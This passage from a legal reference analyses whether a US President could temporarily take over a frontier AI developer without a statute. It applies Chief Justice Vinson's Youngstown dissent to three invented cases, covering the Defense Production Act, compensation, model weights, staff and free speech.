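H.R. 7688 would extend the DPA to September 2031 and narrow Title I. A President could use the priority power only for a national emergency that he had declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill 41–0 in April, but nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service, whose account of the bill includes no power to take possession of a company. The new condition might not restrain a President much, since he declares national emergencies himself. In June, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Palmer, 2026), a one-sentence proposal from an Alabama congressman, offered the House the same extension without the limits.

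The November elections have made it hard to predict what will happen to these bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, and that incoming chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had not ruled out a select panel on AI, which could study federal control of developers. Some incoming committee leaders have been lobbying against the panel to protect their own jurisdictions.

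From January the Democrats will therefore have the votes to defeat any bill that authorizes a takeover. But if the President seized a developer first and vetoed a bill to return it, they would need eleven Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives to override the veto, assuming every member voted.

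## Could the theory justify a temporary takeover of an AI developer?

No court has decided whether a President may take over an AI developer without a statute, and few writers have discussed the question in terms of *Youngstown*. The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution*, published while Joe Biden was president, makes the fullest argument that a President may. It proposes that Biden declare a national emergency and use his war powers to take "just enough control" of companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind. He would appoint nonvoting directors to their boards, who could read every internal document about AI development, and he would pass their reports on to Congress. The order could lapse after a year unless security concerns justified renewing it.

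The article gives two reasons why Youngstown would not rule out a temporary takeover: the AI companies would remain in private hands, and the steel companies had not been developing something that might threaten the existence of the state. But the steel companies also remained in private hands, so the first reason does not distinguish the two cases. The second reason is stronger, but it shows only that the emergency would be greater, and Justices Black and Douglas would have ruled against Truman however great the emergency was.

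This theory also differs from Vinson's. The New Republic calls the power "inherent", as the government's lawyers did before Judge Pine, and does not tie it to a program that Congress enacted. It suggests that in a true emergency the President could ignore the Supreme Court, as Lincoln defied Chief Justice Taney in 1861. Vinson, by contrast, assumed that the courts could make Sawyer return the mills.

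Other writers mostly treat the steel case as an obstacle or a contrast. The law firm Jones Walker distinguishes ordering a company to sell its AI from ordering it to remove the safety controls first, and thinks the second order raises questions under *Youngstown*. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* contrasts Truman, who acted against the owners' wishes, with the Trump administration, which has so far taken its stakes with the companies' consent. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues for public ownership on policy grounds. Vinson's theory could not support that, because it covers only temporary possession.

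### Three hypothetical cases

The three cases below are invented. The analysis of how the eight conditions apply to them, including the verdicts, is this reference's own except where a source is cited.

In Case A, a developer sells the Defense Department a model under a contract that rules out certain military uses. The department asks the developer to lift the limits. The developer refuses but keeps supplying the model for all other uses. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 was much like this.

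In Case B, a developer is about to withdraw a model that several defense systems run on. Congress has funded those systems, and no replacement will be ready for six months. That figure is realistic, given that when Defense Secretary Hegseth cut Anthropic off, he said his department would keep using its technology for up to six months, as The UnPopulist's *Trump Wants to Destroy Anthropic Because It Is Doing Congress' Job* reported.

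In Case C, the government wants to stop a training run that officials think will produce a dangerous model, or to keep thieves from copying model weights. No procurement program is failing. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) recommends a similar response if officials see signs that AI has begun to improve itself very rapidly. Under its plan, the government would halt the system's development, secure its weights and bring together experts within 48 hours. The weights need securing because stolen copies could spread irreversibly.

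| Condition | Case A: limits on military use | Case B: model about to be withdrawn | Case C: dangerous training run or theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emergency, with solid evidence | Weak, and the company would dispute it | Strong | Possibly the gravest, but hard to prove in public |
| 2. An enacted program would fail | Probably not | Yes, for the systems that need the model | No procurement program; other laws fit badly |
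| 3. A whole industry's output is at stake | No | No, but there is no substitute for six months | No |
| 4. The President has exhausted the procedures | No | Only if an order to keep supplying the model would not work | Few procedures exist |
| 5. No statute prohibits seizure | Met | Met | Met |
| 6. Public use, with compensation | Met, at an uncertain price | Met, at an uncertain price | Doubtful, because the government might deny that it owes anything |
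| 7. Temporary, and preserves the status quo | No, because the aim is to change the terms | Mostly | Yes for a pause; less clearly for the weights |
| 8. Prompt report and promise to obey Congress | Possible | Possible | Possible, though much of the evidence may be secret |

### The emergency and the enacted program

The steel companies did not answer the government's affidavits. An AI developer would be foolish to do the same, since it usually knows more about its model than officials do.

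The government would find a seizure easiest to justify in Case B. It could produce the shutdown date and a list of affected systems, and the company could dispute little except how long a replacement would take. In Case A, officials would have to show what the contract limits prevent soldiers from doing and why that matters enough to justify seizing a company.

Case C could involve the worst danger and the most contested evidence. In 2026 the government required temporary restrictions on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model because officials believed its safeguards could be bypassed. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that the government gave the company no evidence or specifics, and that Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify broad restrictions. Vinson mentioned the confidential information a President may have, but relied on sworn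 affidavits instead. A judge who followed him would want comparable evidence, perhaps presented in a closed hearing.

The three cases differ most in whether they meet the requirement of an enacted program. In Case A, the government could accept the developer's terms instead of seizing the company. Vinson answered the same objection by arguing that higher steel prices would have wrecked price control, which Congress had also enacted. So the government would have to name a law that accepting the developer's terms would defeat.

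The theory could not justify a takeover based on the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use", because that demand came from a memorandum by Hegseth, not from Congress. General funding for military AI gives it little support either, since a program does not fail because one supplier's product comes with limits. The money Congress voted in 2025 for AI in attack drones offers stronger support. If a funded drone had to choose its own targets, the developer's terms ruled this out, and no rival would supply the software, the terms would block something Congress had paid for.

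Even then, the company could ask whether Congress had voted for drones that choose their own targets or only for drones that use some AI. In Youngstown, Justice Frankfurter quoted Justice Holmes's view that the duty to execute the laws does not require a President "to achieve more than Congress sees fit to leave within his power."

Case B meets the condition much more easily, but price still matters. If the developer would keep the model running for more money, the government should pay, because there is no longer a price control law that this would break. A government lawyer might answer that Congress had not appropriated enough, and that the President has to respect the spending limit while keeping the systems running. This copies Vinson's argument about two programs, but it fails because a seizure also costs money that Congress has not appropriated. Case B is therefore convincing only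 if the developer can't continue, or won't at any reasonable price.

In Case C the President needs some other law to execute. For theft of the weights, the obvious choice is the federal laws against hacking and stealing trade secrets. Those laws would justify investigating the thieves, and *Neagle* would support sending guards, but seizing the victim's property would be an odd way to enforce a law against theft. Export controls let the government forbid a developer to send technology abroad, but they do little about a thief who ignores them and nothing about a training run that stays inside the country.

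President Trump's 2026 executive order on frontier models is no better as a basis for seizure. According to the Cairo Review, it set up a voluntary 30-day process for developers to give the government early access to new models, and rejected a licensing system. The order is also his own policy rather than Congress's, so a President who seized a company to enforce it would be doing what Black accused Truman of doing.

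The strongest case for a takeover probably rests on protecting the defense program as a whole. If a model could disable military networks, it would threaten every weapon that depends on them, and Vinson spoke of programs "essential to survival of the Nation". But officials would have to show that this model was likely to do such damage soon. Fowler could estimate in weeks when a steel strike would stop weapons production, but nobody can yet make a comparable estimate about a model still in training. The argument would also cover any laboratory, bank or power company whose failure might hurt the armed forces.

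### Can another company supply the model?

The steel strike threatened nearly all of the country's steel output, but the withdrawal of one AI company would not cut off the supply of AI to a comparable degree. The Center for American Progress lists three American developers with a clear lead, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and adds that Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft are also developing frontier models. Rozenshtein notes that during the Anthropic dispute, Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms even for classified work. The availability of other developers probably defeats the argument for a takeover in Case A.

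It is not quite fatal in Case B, because a military system may need one particular model. Engineers have tested that model for the task, installed it on a classified network and written software around its behavior. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier developer, points out that the leading developers overtake one another within weeks, but that the military often cares more about reliability than about having the newest model. So a fairly old model could be hard to replace even when several rivals have better ones.

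A government lawyer could say that Vinson cared about the whole industry only because a total shutdown left the country with no other source of steel. In Case B the military also has no other source, at least for six months. This reading of Vinson is fair, and it fits his reliance on the 1941 seizure of a single aircraft plant.

But a steel shortage would have hurt almost every weapon, while the loss of a model hurts only the systems built on it. Some of these systems could wait. A tool that helps a shipyard plan its work is less urgent than one that warns a ship about incoming missiles, so the government would have to make its case for each system.

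The developer could also argue that the government had created the problem. The military can negotiate in advance for the right to keep using a model, and *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes new federal procurement standards that require irrevocable rights of use. If the government had such a right and a working copy of the model, it could enforce the contract and would have no reason to seize anything. Otherwise, it would be asking a court for a protection that its own officials had failed to negotiate.

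### Procedures and prohibitions

In Case A the President could first issue a rated order under the DPA. It is doubtful that such an order could remove the contract limits, because Commerce Department rules normally let a company turn down a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, although the department can direct otherwise. According to Rozenshtein, the legal analyst Charlie Bullock expects that a company that received such an order would comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend it. A seizure would skip this step, which would give the President an answer, or at least an early indication, within days or weeks.

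Vinson might have been more forgiving than Clark, because he spoke only of procedures for settling the dispute. If the President had negotiated for months, that might have satisfied Vinson, but it would not have satisfied Clark.

A rated order fits Case B far better. The government would be asking for six more months of a service the developer already provides, which is among the easiest things to demand under the DPA. But an order would not help if the company had run out of money or its engineers had left, and the President could not issue a new one if Congress had let that part of the act expire.

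Nothing similar exists for a dangerous training run. The DPA is for obtaining goods and services, and it has no procedure for stopping a company from making something. The President could perhaps allocate the developer's computers to defense work, leaving none for the training run, but a judge might well see this as a pretext.

No statute expressly forbids a seizure in any of the three cases, so all of them would meet Vinson's fifth condition as he applied it. But the Cairo Review mentions a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If Congress debated and rejected a provision like this, developers could cite that vote against a seizure, as opponents of the steel seizure cited the 1947 vote.

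### What would the government owe?

Douglas and Vinson agreed that the government must pay even for a temporary seizure. The owner usually gets something like a fair rent. For a mill, a court can work that out from its output and the price of steel.

A frontier developer is harder to value, because investors are mostly paying for what it may do later. According to jhallard, these companies trade at around 25 times their revenue, are far from profitable and have promised to buy billions or tens of billions of dollars of computing power. In *Pewee Coal*, four justices thought that a government that takes over a business should bear its losses as well as keep its profits. On that view, a seizure by the President could leave Congress with an enormous bill.

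The damage might also be impossible to price. In 1952 Black thought that seizing working businesses would cause losses "difficult, if not incapable, of measurement", though the steel companies in that case kept their managers and customers. An AI developer could lose its best researchers, and its trade secrets could leak.

In a current lawsuit, xAI claims that a California law, AB 2013, takes its property without payment by making it disclose information about its training data. Lawfare reported that a federal court refused in March to block it, because xAI had not shown that the general disclosures the law requires would threaten any trade secret, and that the company appealed. A seizure would give officials access to far more than a general description, so the owners of a seized developer would have a much stronger claim than xAI.

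In Case C the government might argue that it owes nothing because it is preventing a danger, not taking property for its own use. The New Republic makes a similar argument when it calls its plan a collection of intelligence and not a taking. But eminent domain was the only power to seize that Vinson identified. If halting a training run is a taking, the government has to pay. If it is ordinary safety regulation, the government owes much less but needs a law to enforce, and in Case C there may not be one.

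### Could the government give the company back?

A takeover of an AI developer would be harder to undo than Truman's seizure of the steel mills, which he could return in working order, with their managers still in place, on the day he lost in the Supreme Court.

Model weights can be copied in hours. The government could return the originals, but the developer could never be sure that no copy remained on a government computer. Each additional copy would also give thieves another target, which would work against the purpose of the takeover if it was meant to prevent theft.

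A seized AI model could be easier to return in its original condition than a factory, because the government could keep an untouched copy from the day of the seizure, whatever changes officials made to the version in use. It would be harder to restore secrecy or make up for lost time.

Lost time matters because a developer's value depends on staying ahead. The Center for American Progress defines frontier models by comparison with the best models of the day. Unlike a steel mill, which is the same mill after six months of standing still, a developer may no longer be at the frontier. jhallard thinks a model obtained under government pressure would fall behind the leading commercial ones within about three months. He put the American lead over Chinese developers at about seven months in early 2026.

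The staff are a bigger problem. Much of a developer's success depends on its researchers' tacit knowledge, which they could not easily write down and the government can't seize. The government also can't make them work. California, where many of them are based, does not enforce noncompete agreements, and many leading researchers are already rich enough to leave on principle. In jhallard's scenario, the government forces a developer to make a model stop refusing certain military work. Work at the developer slows, three or four important people resign within a month, and the resulting reorganization delays everything else. Investors then become nervous and customers look elsewhere.

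This thought experiment comes from one former insider, whose essay also makes a good case against it. Developers are automating their own research, so they may come to depend on fewer people. A company that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but one run by 15 executives with automated research would be much more like an ordinary defense contractor. A takeover might therefore be easier to reverse in a few years than it would be now.

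These problems affect the three cases very differently. They are worst in Case A, where the government would seize the company to change its terms, and possibly its model, which is the opposite of a stay. In Case B the government only wants an existing model to keep running. That takes some engineers, the weights and enough computers, but much less of the tacit knowledge needed to build the next model. Customers could keep using the same product, though some would surely leave.

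The comparison with a stay fits Case C well. Congress cannot make a model's weights secret again once thieves have published them, but a paused training run can usually restart from a saved copy. A pause would leave Congress with a real decision to make, as Taft's withdrawal of the oil lands did. But the government already owned the land Taft withdrew, and to justify taking over an AI developer, it would have to explain why it needed to run the company when an order to stop training would be enough.

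In all three cases the President could report to Congress the next morning and promise to obey its decision. For restrictions on AI models, the Center for American Progress has proposed mandatory disclosures, access to the courts and perhaps a power for Congress to override the restrictions. A promise like Truman's falls short of those safeguards because the President could veto a bill ending the takeover, though an expiry date would help.

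### How the majority would see the three cases

A seizure in Case A would almost certainly fall into the weakest of Jackson's categories of presidential power, because Congress has already provided rated orders and two narrow seizure statutes. Jackson wrote that Congress had "not left seizure of private property an open field", and the steel case is now a strong reason to read these laws as limits.

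Case B depends on why the developer is withdrawing its model. If it can continue but refuses, the President has procedures to follow and the seizure falls into the weakest category. If it has collapsed, the statutes may not help, and the President could argue that Congress has been silent. Jackson would still have been hard to persuade. He denied that the Commander in Chief may seize people or property "because they are important or even essential for the military and naval establishment".

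Case C is the most likely of the three to fall into Jackson's uncertain middle category, because Congress has not said what to do about a dangerous training run. It is also the strongest case under Clark's test. With no procedure to follow, the President's power would depend on how grave the emergency was, and the imminent theft of a very dangerous model by a hostile state could be extremely grave. Burton also left open the case of a threatened attack. Case C might therefore attract more votes from the Youngstown majority than the other two cases, even though it fits Vinson's theory worst because it lacks an enacted program.

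The theory would still be unlikely to win in court. Black and Douglas would have required a statute. Frankfurter would have looked for a long and accepted practice, and no President has ever seized a software company to stop it from developing something. Clark considered how grave the emergency was, so the government would probably lose his vote as well if it could show only a possible danger.

### Free speech

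Seizing the steel mills raised no free speech question, but an AI developer is somewhere between a newspaper and a steel mill. Millions of people ask its models about politics, history and their own lives, and its employees decide how the models should answer.

The objection is strongest in Case A if the government wants to retrain the model as well as change the contract. The developer could then argue that it was being forced to express values it rejects. Rozenshtein cites *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court recognized that some decisions about what an algorithm shows people are protected expression, although several justices questioned how far that protection extends. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, studied proposals to license models and classify AI research. They concluded that the First Amendment may give a model's algorithms or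 outputs some protection, but that this protection does not rule out regulation.

The government's best reply is that it wants a tool for its own use. Nobody who receives a targeting report from a military computer thinks the developer is expressing an opinion, and the company could still sell its ordinary model to everyone else and criticize the Pentagon freely. This reply would probably win if officials altered only a separate military version.

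The theory stops working when the government takes over the whole company. The President's appointees would then control the model that the public uses, and possibly records of what people had asked it. Douglas warned that while "a kindly President" was using seizure to raise wages, another might use it to prevent a wage increase. If a President seized a developer to remove its limits on military use, his successor could cite that precedent to seize it and change what its models tell voters.

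Motive would matter too. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Anthropic's complaint against the government claimed that the Pentagon had punished the company, without notice or a hearing, for speaking about AI safety and for lobbying. Just Security's *The War on Anthropic* called the government's action a pretextual and unlawful punishment. If a President seized a company after a similar public quarrel, a court would have trouble finding, as Vinson did in 1952, that the President's only purpose was to execute the laws.

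Case B mostly avoids this problem because the government wants the model to stay as it is. In Case C, an order to stop training would prevent a company from making something that might later produce speech. That objection is weaker than the one against compelled speech, particularly if the government issued the order because the model could break into computer networks.

### The best argument for Case B, and the best answer

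With favorable facts, a government lawyer could make the following argument. American forces are in combat, and the system that warns them of incoming missiles runs on one company's model. Congress paid for the system and voted to keep it going. The company has run out of money, and its cloud provider will switch off the model on Friday. Ordering the company to perform would be useless because it can't, and the older seizure laws deal with manufacturing plants. The President will therefore take possession of the weights, and of enough of the business to run them, for six months. He will keep the present managers, leave the model unchanged, pay a fair rent and return everything immediately if Congress asks.

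This case is stronger than Truman's in three respects. Congress has provided no obvious procedure, the order has an end date, and the government will not change wages or anything else the company had decided. Vinson would very likely have upheld it. Clark might have too, and Frankfurter left open whether a President could make a short seizure that ended automatically.

The best argument against a takeover is that the President would almost always have something else to try. If the developer can keep the model running but refuses, he can issue a rated order under the Defense Production Act (DPA). If it is willing but has no money, he can buy a license or a copy of the model, which a bankrupt company would have good reason to sell. He can also issue a rated order to the cloud provider. That leaves a developer that refuses to sell at any price while the DPA has lapsed, or one whose creditors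 can't agree on a sale before the shutdown. In the first case, he would be claiming a power just after Congress had let a milder one expire. The second is a real emergency, but a court that could halt the shutdown for a few days would probably solve it.

A defense program can also fail without the President having broken his duty. Contractors go bankrupt and weapons arrive late, and nobody thinks he may take over each supplier to keep Congress's plans on schedule. So Congress's funding alone can't justify a takeover. This doesn't refute the lawyer's example, because missile warnings during a war are a much stronger reason than a late delivery.

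Vinson's theory also limits the length of the seizure. It allows the President to act until Congress can, and Congress can pass a short law in days when it wants to. A President who seized the model on Friday might have a respectable argument for the first two or three weeks, but he would need a vote in Congress to justify the rest of the six months.
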